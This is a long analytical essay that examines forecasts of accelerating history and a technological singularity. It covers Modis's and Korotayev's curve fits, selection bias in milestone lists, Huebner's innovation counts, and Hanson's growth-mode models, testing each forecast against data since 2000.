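Modis fitted two curves to his complexity figures, plotting them against each milestone's position in the list, from 1 to 28, rather than its date. One curve was exponential. The other was bell-shaped and described the growth rate of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially at first and later levels off.

Modis's exponential curve is essentially Korotayev's hyperbola. Each gap between milestones is about 0.47 times as long as the one before, so the remaining gaps add up to a finite total and the rate becomes infinite at a definite date. The rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones and hyperbolically with time. Modis and Korotayev therefore describe the past in much the same way but extend the pattern differently.

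From the Internet onwards, the exponential curve gave gaps between milestones of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, shrinking to only five days within 25 years. The bell-shaped curve gave gaps of 38, 45, 69 and 124 years. Modis preferred it partly because he found the other forecast absurd and partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. A level of 30% means that if the exponential curve were correct, random errors would produce a fit at least this poor about three times in ten, not that the curve has a 30% chance of being right. The test rules out neither curve, and in the 2012 chapter Modis called the slightly better fit a weak argument.

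The data also contain no decline, so the whole falling side of the bell-shaped curve is extrapolation. The 28 milestones give 27 gaps, and the curve peaks at milestone 27.89, just after the last measured gap.

One of Modis's two general reasons for expecting a decline is that natural growth, such as the spread of rabbits in a fenced field, slows as it approaches a limit, so growth that looks exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve. Kurzweil replied, in comments published with Modis's chapter, that he had made the same point about individual technologies. He argued that when one reaches its limit, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially. Modis argued that such a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

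Kurzweil's reply is about computing power and does not defend the milestone charts. In the same comments, Vinge wrote that the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence would need. If he is right, the spacing of past milestones cannot settle the matter. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* suggests that growth, on Modis's account, might be limited by how fast societies can learn and extract energy. Evidence about those limits would support a logistic curve far better than the dates do.

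The other reason comes from physics. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy, or disorder, increases. When cream is poured into coffee, the two liquids are at first separate and easy to describe. They then form complicated swirls, and finally mix into a uniform drink that is again easy to describe. If human society follows the same course, its complexity must eventually fall. But societies constantly take in energy and materials from outside, while nothing more is added to the cup. Even if the comparison holds, it gives no reason to think that complexity is peaking now. Modis acknowledges that the relationship between complexity and entropy does not hold rigorously in every case.

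### How the forecasts have done

By 2012 the first milestone the exponential curve predicted was overdue, and Modis saw no candidate for it. About ten years later, in *An Update*, a follow-up to his 2002 paper, he wrote that none of the milestones the exponential curve had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The bell-shaped curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested it might be a group of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

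Whether the earlier forecasts failed depends partly on who decides what counts as a milestone. In the 2012 chapter, Modis mentions a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people would remember Facebook in a thousand years. An author who agreed with her could have counted Facebook, which opened to the general public in 2006, as the milestone due around 2008.

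The last part of Modis's exponential forecast is less open to interpretation, because it predicted a milestone every six days by 2022, and no plausible list could contain that many. This counts against the curve as he dated it, although he thought the date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. It does not count against every curve that becomes infinite. Korotayev's curve ends later and would put milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but he does not expect it to hold this close to the end.

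The first forecast from the bell-shaped curve was also wrong. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and it came ten years earlier than he had forecast. The gap from the previous milestone, in 1995, was 28 years, compared with 38 on the bell-shaped curve and 13.4 on the exponential one. The bell-shaped curve was closer, but one gap is little evidence, and it depends on Modis's own judgment that AI qualified as a milestone and that nothing between 1995 and 2023 did.

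For the 2025 paper, he restricted the list to human history and collected 128 milestones, which formed 14 clusters from the control of fire to AI. He reused Sagan's and Boyer's lists, added a list he had compiled with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and took another 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing the list.

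Some dates changed considerably. In the earlier combined list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people mastered fire 325,000 years ago. In the new one, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appears roughly 300,000 years ago. The bell-shaped curve fits both lists well because changes on this scale hardly affect it. Modis notes that the forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which have only five gaps between them.

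The new curve peaks at milestone 13.75, and the last gap Modis could measure follows milestone 13. The peak is therefore just beyond the data, as in 2002, but it has moved from about 1990 to the period between the Internet and AI. Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and expects it to add less complexity than AI. He suggests it might be a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

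### Different futures from the same dates

The last five gaps in the 2025 list are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. On average, each is about 0.55 times as long as the one before. The table shows the results of three ways of continuing the sequence. The dates for Modis's curve come from his calculation with all 128 milestones.

| Rule for the gaps after 2023 | Next milestone | The one after | Long-run result |
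|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 0.55 times the one before | 2038 | 2047 | Infinitely many milestones by about 2057 |
| Each equals the last, 28 years | 2051 | 2079 | A constant pace |
| Modis's bell-shaped curve | 2052 | 2092 | Ever longer gaps |

Modis's forecast for the next milestone is almost the same as repeating the last gap. He also forecasts a lasting decline, which is more distinctive but would become visible only with the milestone after that. Korotayev's turning point is another possibility, in which the hyperbola describes the past but acceleration ends before the rate becomes infinite. The lists used by Kurzweil, Panov, Korotayev and Modis all show shrinking gaps, but whether a forecast contains an infinity, an inflection or a decline depends on the function its author chooses.

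A theory of what produces milestones could help with that choice, but Korotayev's and Modis's proposals favor different answers. Korotayev links the rate of milestones to the size of the population, which is still increasing. Modis links complexity to the yearly increase in population about 25 years earlier. By his figures, that yearly increase peaked in 1997 and has since declined. He says the match does not prove causation.

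The forecasts in the table first diverge in 2038. To test them then, someone would have to decide whether any recent event was as important as the Internet, and the authors have no measure of importance that would settle the question.

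## How choosing the milestones can create the acceleration

The shrinking gaps between milestones may reflect how people write lists as much as how history went. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), derived the pattern from a list-maker's two ordinary aims of covering a very long period and including recent events that matter to readers. Someone with both aims can produce shrinking gaps even if history never sped up.

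### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

A logarithmic timeline that counts back from today can cover a long period and still leave room for recent events. Suppose a list-maker spaces four events evenly along it.

| Event, in years ago | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of the time since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 10 | – | – |

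Kurzweil's chart plots the second column against the first on logarithmic scales, so these events would lie exactly on a straight line. Any events with the same spacing would produce the same line.

The same holds for any spacing that puts each event a fixed fraction f as far back as the one before it. If one event happened t years ago, the next happened f × t years ago, and the gap between them is (1 − f) × t, which is proportional to t. Panov's rate, 1 divided by the gap, is then a hyperbola that becomes infinite today.

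Real events could still have come at a constant pace. Suppose something notable happened every year for 10,000 years. There would be 9,000 events between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, 900 between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and 90 between 100 and 10 years ago. Someone who lists three events from each period includes one in 3,000 from the oldest period and one in 30 from the most recent.

The blog post gives the example of someone writing in 1600, who would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as a modern author finds in the twentieth. The modern author reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the transistor separately.

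### The spacing behind Korotayev's curve

Korotayev's formula can be read as a spacing rule. He assigns each rate to the milestone at the start of the gap. In Panov's list, for example, he uses the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 only to calculate the rate for 1950. If a milestone comes x years before 2029, the next one follows after x/2.054, or 0.487x, years. That puts the next milestone 0.513x years before 2029, so each milestone is 1.95 times as far from 2029 as the one after it.

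The 27 milestones in Korotayev's version of Modis's list roughly follow this rule. In the middle of the range, each is half as far from 2029 as the one before, and 18 of the 26 ratios between successive distances lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The spacing also looks even without a future end date. Dividing the time from 10 billion years ago to 10 years ago into tenfold steps puts two, three or four milestones in each. A list-maker who gave each step about the same number of entries would produce a curve very like Korotayev's.

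Korotayev's best-fit curve ends in 2029, later than this explanation implies. A list spaced evenly back from the date it was compiled should give a curve that ends at that date, about 2000. The difference could arise because authors hesitate to call events from the last few decades milestones, which makes the latest gaps longer and moves the fitted end date later.

### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

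In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that paradigm-shifting inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Drum was sympathetic to Kurzweil's forecast, but he asked why the singularity was still 40 years away if the chart implied it was imminent.

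Kurzweil replied by email that no one may extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, because the time axis on such a chart cannot show the future. This is true of an axis that counts back from the present, but Drum had extended the line over 30 years that had already passed. If the line described the pace of history, it should have held for those years too. Korotayev's formula avoids the absurd result by counting from 2029, an assumed end date that does not come from the chart. This gives a wait of about 12 years in 2005.

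Kurzweil also wrote that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past, which gave it up as a basis for forecasting. But the choice of milestones can make past change appear to accelerate even if it did not.

He offered a different kind of chart for forecasts, which plots a quantity on a logarithmic scale against ordinary dates. His example showed how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. He accepted that even a straight line on this chart needs support from an analysis of physical limits, which he said he had done for computing and communication.

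Adoption times are better evidence than lists of milestones, because researchers can measure how long a technology took to spread without deciding how it ranks beside the first mammals. The choice of technologies can still bias the result, and the record is too short to show that the spread of telephones continues a trend that began with farming or with life.

### A singularity that is near from any date

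Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took Drum's point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from his online book The Technium. He argued that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. Benjamin Franklin, in his example, could have drawn it in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin died in 1790, but the example works with any observer. Kelly called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential growth.

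Kelly's argument also requires each generation to choose its milestones afresh and favour its own time. If Modis's list is cut off at 1800, its milestones do not close in on that date in the regular way that the full list seems to close in on the present. The last gap, from the Renaissance to the industrial revolution, lasts 314 years and begins only 339 years before 1800. To find the same pattern, Franklin would have had to write his own list, with more events from the eighteenth century.

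Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and again recommended an ordinary time axis. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that the level reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million along a curve that looked identical, and that growth changed society.

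This is a good answer for quantities such as computing power, where a forecaster can name a level that matters and estimate when the trend will reach it. It doesn't work for the milestones, because the chart shows only how far apart they are. In a comment thread under a 2026 republication of the essay, someone who appears to be Kelly conceded that he had confused exponential growth with an abrupt change of phase, which could come at any time. An argument about the shape of a curve cannot rule out such a change.

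The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, proposed a similar pattern and then questioned it. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came 256 lifetimes before it, and farming 128. The numbers keep halving, down to half a lifetime for the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Exact halving corresponds to a coefficient of 2 in Korotayev's formula, close to Korotayev's own value of 2.054.

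Schmidhuber's older entries cover far more time than his recent ones. The entry at eight lifetimes, around 1400, includes the Mongol empire, guns, European printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution, which together span roughly four centuries. The entry at one lifetime, around 1960, covers a couple of decades.

He warned readers that he might be finding patterns that suited him, because he was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the end of the series. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noted European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. By continuing to halve the gaps, this historian would have predicted that history would converge in 1540.

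Schmidhuber suggested that people, and whole societies in their history books, may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length the further back they are. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. This would produce the same even spacing as in the blog post, but memory would cause it instead of a list-maker's design. He posed this as a question and did not abandon the pattern. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), he described a version that starts with the Big Bang and still converges in about 2040.

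### Agreement between separate lists

Kurzweil (2006) defended himself against the charge of choosing convenient points by saying that he had used other people's lists. These people were not trying to prove or disprove his thesis, and most did not discuss acceleration. They disagreed about matters such as when farming or language began, but their points still fell along a line. He counted fourteen lists in this defence, although the book's chart has fifteen.

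The defence works against the accusation that Kurzweil picked the events to fit, but not against a bias that the compilers share. They wrote in the same few decades for readers who wanted to know how their world came about. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one of the lists, compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Recorded history takes up only about ten seconds of it, so Sagan enlarged the scale towards the present, as the blog post describes, setting out December in more detail than the earlier months and 31 December in more detail still.

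Korotayev's comparison of Modis with Panov is the best case for independence between milestone lists. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists writing in Russian and another nine were Russian translations. But the two men compiled their lists within a few years of each other, and both wanted to connect the origin of life with their own time.

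Korotayev thinks the close match between the curves fitted to different milestone lists reflects a law that governs evolution on Earth, and he republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). The curves would also match if the people who compiled the lists shared a habit of spacing milestones in a similar way, because each curve depends only on the time between milestones. Compiling more lists today could not settle which explanation is right, since the new compilers might share the same habit.

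### Lists from earlier centuries

Older lists could help to show whether the acceleration is real or comes from how authors select milestones. If Korotayev's curve describes history, a fair-minded author in 1525 should have found few milestones in the preceding century. If authors favour their own time, the century before each list should contain about the same number of milestones, whenever the list was written. The table gives the average number expected in that century for each list. The last column assumes that every author treats the present as modern authors do.

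| Date of the list | If Korotayev's curve is real | If authors favour their own time |
|---|---|---|
| 1525 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1800 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace provided something close to such a list in 1898. He counted 24 inventions and discoveries of the first rank in the nineteenth century and 15 in all earlier ages, so his own century received about 60% of the entries. On Korotayev's curve, about one in six of the milestones since the invention of writing would fall in that century. Modis's combined list has no milestone between the industrial revolution, which he dates to 1775, and 1900. Railways, anaesthetics and the theory of evolution, all on Wallace's list, were no longer separate entries a century later.

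Wallace wanted to celebrate his century and listed only inventions and discoveries, so his count is not a fair sample. A proper test would use many chronicles and textbooks by authors with no such purpose. It would also have to leave out prehistory, because authors before the nineteenth century knew almost nothing about the age of the Earth. Within recorded history, researchers could check whether later lists give later fitted end dates or whether the date stays the same, as it should if the singularity is real.

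### Simulated lists

Simulations can show how much of the fit would come from selection alone. A researcher would generate events at a constant pace, choose some of them with a probability inversely proportional to their age, and fit Korotayev's curve to the result. The outcome is partly predictable without a simulation, because this procedure scatters events at random along a logarithmic timeline. With 26 gaps over the range Modis covers, the straight line on a log-log chart would typically have an R² of around 0.96, even though the events occurred at a constant pace.

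Korotayev's 0.999 is higher because the milestones are spaced more evenly than they would be by chance. In a random scatter, about 11 of the 26 milestones would be more than two-thirds as far from the end date as the milestone before, but none in the list is. Either a very regular acceleration or Modis's clustering of the dates, which merged events that were close together into a single milestone, could explain this. A useful simulation would therefore have to copy his grouping as well as the compilers' choices.

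### Importance measured separately

A list would be less open to this bias if it didn't depend on an author's judgement of which events were large enough to include. In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested measuring capabilities directly, such as transport speed, data channel capacity and the cost of computation. He said that some had followed exponential trends and some had not. This mixed result is informative because an author with a fixed habit of spacing milestones would find acceleration everywhere.

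Agreement between reference works is weaker evidence. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a researcher named Woodley compared one long series of innovations with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. But Murray also relied on reference works. The correlation suggests that historians agree on what was important, and they could agree because they all judge the past from the present.

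### Huebner's count of innovations

Woodley examined a series from the physicist Jonathan Huebner's *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). Huebner took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology by Bunch and Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve he fitted rose until 1873 and then fell. By the 1990s, the rate was about seven events a year per billion people. Adler notes that this was also the rate in 1600.

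A list of thousands of events suits the question better than a list of 27, because its compilers did not have to combine centuries of events into one entry. It still favours the recent past. Huebner pointed out that 37 of the entries are space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which added little to the first. He argued that the decline would be steeper without such entries.

The twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but fewer per person, because population grew faster. Milestone curves are not divided by population, so they should be compared with the total number of innovations. Multiplying Huebner's fitted rate by population gives the following changes in that total.

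| Period | Events per year, Huebner's fitted curve | Milestone rate, Korotayev's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 to 1873 | Rises almost sixfold, from about 4 to 21 | Rises less than threefold |
| 1873 to 2000 | Rises about 1.7-fold, from 21 to 36 | Rises more than fivefold |

Huebner's list therefore supports a strong acceleration up to the late nineteenth century, but much less acceleration after that than the milestone charts show. Recent milestones determine the date that forecasts give for a singularity, so the list and the charts disagree about the period that matters most to those forecasts.

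Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to a chart of a few dozen milestones. John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but explained them differently. He argued that more and more innovation takes place inside machines, where people no longer notice it, as with the computation behind a car's design and supply chain. Huebner answered that a development historians of technology do not notice is probably minor.

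That answer assumes that historians can judge which inventions are important, which is the point in dispute. Huebner's second series doesn't depend on their judgment, because a patent office records inventions as they arrive. American patents per resident peaked in 1916 and then mostly declined, with an upswing in the 1990s. But changes in the law also affect patent counts, by altering what people can patent and how readily they do so.

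Huebner concluded that technology was 85% of the way to an economic limit, or possibly a limit of the human brain. His figures could have another explanation. He acknowledged that much of the world's population growth took place in poor countries that contributed little to new technology, which would lower the world rate per person even if inventors elsewhere were as productive as before.

The 2006 blogger had explained the historical part of the acceleration by population growth, at a rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people, but could not say how much of the pattern was due to population and how much to selection. If population alone set the pace, innovations per head should have stayed level, but in Huebner's series they more than doubled between 1600 and 1873 and had lost most of that gain by 2000.

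## Forecasts from a sequence of growth modes

A forecaster does not need to choose milestones if a measured quantity shows when the pace of history changed. Hanson used world product this way. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits him as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper uses 54 data points, from two million BC to AD 2000. They are De Long's estimates, except that Hanson replaced the population figures for dates before 10,000 BC. He expressed world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

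### A sum of four exponentials

He first modelled world product as a sum of quantities that each grow at a constant rate. The growth rate of the total can rise even though the rate of each part stays the same. Suppose one part of an economy produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every century, while another produces 1 unit a year and doubles every decade. After 100 years the faster-growing part is only about half as large as the slower one, but after 200 years it is about 260 times as large, and the whole economy doubles almost every decade.

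Hanson chose the sizes and growth rates that best fit the logarithms of the data. He used four terms because three fit visibly worse.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Speed-up over the mode before | World product growth due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – | About 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 doublings | 8.7 doublings |
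| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 doublings | 7.5 doublings |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 doublings | 3.2 doublings |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 doublings | More than 6.3 doublings |

A speed-up of 7 doublings means growth became 2⁷, or 128, times as fast. Hanson added the first row for comparison, and it is not part of the fit. Its last figure counts doublings of brain size, not of world product.

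He reported an average error of 1.8%, presumably on the logarithmic scale he used for fitting, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But he could not match the 58-year mode to any known way of producing things. He suspected it appeared only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to describe.

### A formula for gradual change

To allow for gradual change, he replaced the sum with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. They call it a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

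C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes, and a sets how sharply the new one takes over. If a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. If a is very large, the total is close to whichever mode is larger, so growth switches abruptly. If a is close to 0, the change takes a very long time. Hanson combined hunting with farming this way, then combined the result with industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Speed-up over the mode before | World product growth due to the mode | Value of a |
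|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – | About 16 doublings | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 doublings | 8.9 doublings | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 doublings | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 doublings | More than 9.2 doublings | 0.094 |

Hanson took the high value for farming as a sign that farming replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. He took the low value for industry as a sign that industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial methods improved farms.

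Both models have eight adjustable numbers, and the CES model's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, this would favour the CES model by about 11 to 1. But the main errors are waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points have similar errors and the real advantage is smaller.

The model's most surprising estimate is that industry overtakes farming in 2020. When an earlier draft gave 2019, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) asked whether agriculture could really still be producing more than industry. Hanson (2000) replied that growth halfway through the transition is only half its final rate, so an economy that doubled every 15 years was consistent with the model. In the May version he conceded that much of the "old" mode must lie outside farming.

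The formula also implies that the modes cannot literally be sectors whose outputs add up to world product. With a = 0.094, two modes of equal size together produce 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times as much as either would alone.

### The rule for the next jump

For his forecast, Hanson assumed that the speedup in growth at each transition and the amount the economy grows before the next mode arrives are both drawn from distributions that stay the same over time. Past transitions are then samples from the same distributions as the next one.

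Applying the three speed-ups in the CES model to a 6.3-year doubling time gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." Applying the four speed-ups in the other model to a 15-year doubling time gives new doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Hanson preferred the CES model.

An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, describes how the change might look if it were as gradual as the transition to industry. In his scenario, growth is 6% in 2040 and 8% in 2042, then rises to 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in the next four years. People who waited for clear evidence would have very little time to prepare.

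The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience on the second page of *Superintelligence* (2014). He gives the doubling times from the CES model and says that if another transition of similar size occurred, the world economy would double about every two weeks. He also notes that the economy has not yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time.

### How the forecast changed

| Date | New doubling time | When the new mode would arrive |
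|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| March to May 2000 | Weeks | Within a century |
| December 2000 | Days | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | No date |
| Later blog posts | About a month, or less | Within about a century |

The 1998 forecast comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short message to a mailing list. The forecast's range matches a sum of exponentials. In the version that Finney quoted two years later, the smallest speed-up was 1.9 doublings and the largest was 7.3. These would shorten a 15-year doubling time to four years and about five weeks, respectively.

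By March 2000, Hanson was forecasting that the next growth mode would have a doubling time of weeks (*Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, 2000). The main change was the CES formula, which replaced the 58-year and 15-year modes with a single mode that doubles every 6.3 years. This removed the two small speed-ups and more than halved the doubling time from which the forecast starts.

The later change from weeks to days may be mostly a change of unit, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days. The wording of the conclusion also changed. In May 2000 Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The later version quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* has "could see" instead of "will likely see", and "two weeks or less" instead of "perhaps as short as two weeks".

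The 2008 forecast mixes two starting doubling times. As Econlib (2008) quotes it, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and an economy that doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and 15 years divided by 60 is three months. The stated range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, although the 60-fold figure comes from comparing farming with a 15-year doubling time. Hanson also thought the opening of the published article was too bold. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that his draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

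### The margin of error

The CES estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks lie close together, but three cases give little idea of how far the next could differ. The following calculation, which is not Hanson's, adds a margin of error. It treats the speed-ups, measured in doublings, as independent draws from a normal distribution. If n past speed-ups have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the next one should fall within this range 95% of the time:

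m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t widens the range because a few cases give a poor estimate of the true spread. It is 12.7 for two cases, 4.3 for three and 3.2 for four. The CES speed-ups of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings average 7.47, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the range is 5.6 to 9.3 doublings. Growth would become 48 to 650 times as fast, and the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 3.5 and 48 days.

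The table repeats the calculation for other ways of counting past growth modes. The first four rows start from a doubling time of 6.3 years and the last two from one of 15 years.

| Cases counted | Speed-ups, in doublings | 95% range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES model | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 3.5 to 48 days |
| CES model without animal brains | 7.9, 7.2 | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| CES model, with 100,000 people at two million BC | 6.5, 8.7, 7.2 | 7 hours to 20 months |
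| CES model in the draft of March 2000 | 3.4, 7.2, 7.2 | Half an hour to 200 years |
| Four-term model | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 3 hours to 480 years |
| Four-term model, with the 58-year mode as part of the change to industry | 7.2, 8.1, 5.8 | 19 hours to 6 years |

The four-term model's range runs from an economy that doubles within hours to one that grows far more slowly than today's, so it includes the possibility of no acceleration. Much of that width depends on whether the 58-year mode counts as a separate mode. If it does, two of the four past speed-ups were small. If it is only an intermediate stage, those two combine into a single speed-up of 5.8 doublings, and every value in the range is an acceleration.

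The prehistoric figures matter almost as much. The draft that Finney quoted in March 2000 still used De Long's older population estimates. Its CES model had two modes before farming, and the later one grew only about ten times as fast as the earlier. By April, Hanson had switched to newer genetic estimates and named animal brains as the earliest mode. He had an independent reason to prefer the newer data, but the close agreement between the three speed-ups first appeared in that revision. That agreement would disappear if the human population two million years ago was a hundred thousand instead of ten thousand.

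Even these ranges may be too narrow. Three or four cases are too few to check whether speed-ups follow a normal distribution. The calculation also treats each past figure as exact and assumes that another transition will come, though the record cannot establish that one will.

In the Overcoming Bias post *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson adds that the typical group grew from 30 people among foragers to a thousand among farmers and a million in industry, each size roughly the square of the one before. If the pattern continued, the next mode would have groups of a trillion. Hanson also proposes that each mode had a main cycle about a third as long as its doubling time.

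In the Overcoming Bias comments, one reader said Hanson was cherry-picking coincidences. Hanson answered that he was reporting every big correlation he could see. That is a fair defence against hiding failures, but some patterns will appear by chance when many features are compared across three modes. Another reader pointed out that the cycle for foragers was the recurrence of ice ages, which human population growth can hardly have controlled.

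### Animal brains as a mode

Excluding animal brains leaves the CES model with only two speed-ups and widens its forecast range to include almost no change. The forecast's precision therefore depends on including animal brains, which are not a measure of economic output.

Hanson took the figure from fossil evidence. Over the past 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Using either rate alone would still make growth in the hunting era 200 to 320 times as fast as the animal growth before it, so the result does not depend much on which measure of animals he chose.

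He included brain growth because he thought a human economy could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a large enough brain, which made brain growth the relevant process before hunting. He acknowledged that it was "not obviously a growth in world product". Even if brains made the economy possible, the ratio between brain growth and population growth may not come from the same distribution as the ratio between farming and industry. The measure also tracks only the largest brain on Earth at each date, while the typical animal hardly changed in size.

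In the 2004 essay, he extended the series further back, to the expansion of the universe. The distance between galaxies should eventually double about every ten billion years, which is 300 times slower than the growth of the largest brains. This figure probably explains why the fastest forecast in the essay is seven days rather than nine. He attributes the expansion to dark energy, which few people would expect to help predict how fast an economy can grow.

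### Growth since 2000

The CES model can already be compared with growth since Hanson fitted it. When two modes are equal in size, as farming and industry are in the model in 2020, growth is the average of their rates. Industry's 6.3-year doubling time is about 11% a year and farming's rate is close to zero, so world product should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020. By the same formula, growth should have risen steadily, from 3.8% in 1955 to 5.0% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2025.

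Actual growth fell instead. A comment under *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's estimates to put growth at a little under 6% in 1955, and describes a decline of almost half since then. Growth was a little over 3% in 2025.

The pandemic makes 2020 a poor test, but a longer period gives the same result. Roodman notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the CES model implies growth by a factor of 2.7. Some of the gap comes from De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the series Hanson used. Applying the same adjustment after 2000 raises the actual factor only to about 2.3.

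The four-term model, in which the economy continues to double every 15 years, implies a factor of about 2.4 for the same period. It did better when Hanson tested both models on the twentieth century. Using only data up to 1900, the four-term model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES model predicted 22-fold. In his series, it grew 37-fold. The CES model was wrong mostly about timing. With data up to 1900, it put the changeover at about 2060 but gave nearly the same final doubling time, 6.4 years.

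The four-term model therefore has the better predictive record, but its past speed-ups vary too much to support a precise forecast. Hanson's doubling time of two weeks comes from the CES model, which predicted that growth would rise after 2000.

In the comments under *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post that defends the idea of separate modes, a defender of the modes argued that the model puts the changeover at 2020 because it fits a single date to industry's slow spread across countries. In his view, industrial economies usually grow by about 3% a year, and latecomers grow faster while catching up. This is plausible, but it would make the 6.3-year doubling time a by-product of averaging across countries. A mature economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, which is only 39 times as fast as farming.

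A critic in the same discussion objected that a model with eight adjustable parameters can fit a lot of irregular data. He suggested generating artificial histories from a smooth but random process of acceleration and fitting a sum of exponentials to them. If those histories also seemed to contain modes, the model's good fit to real history would be weak evidence that modes exist.

### Dates that have already passed

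Hanson estimated when the next mode would arrive by assuming that industry would double world product as many times as an earlier mode had. In the CES model, the next mode arrives in 1976 if industry matches farming and in 1996 if it matches hunting. Both dates had passed when he published them. The four-term model gives 1963, 2032 and 2066.

Hanson then tried another measure, which counts how many times a mode itself doubles while it is the largest. This gives 2067 and 2075 for the CES model. These dates are much later because the count for industry does not start until 2020, so they depend on the changeover date that recent growth has put in doubt. Hanson gave no reason to think that transitions follow one measure rather than the other.

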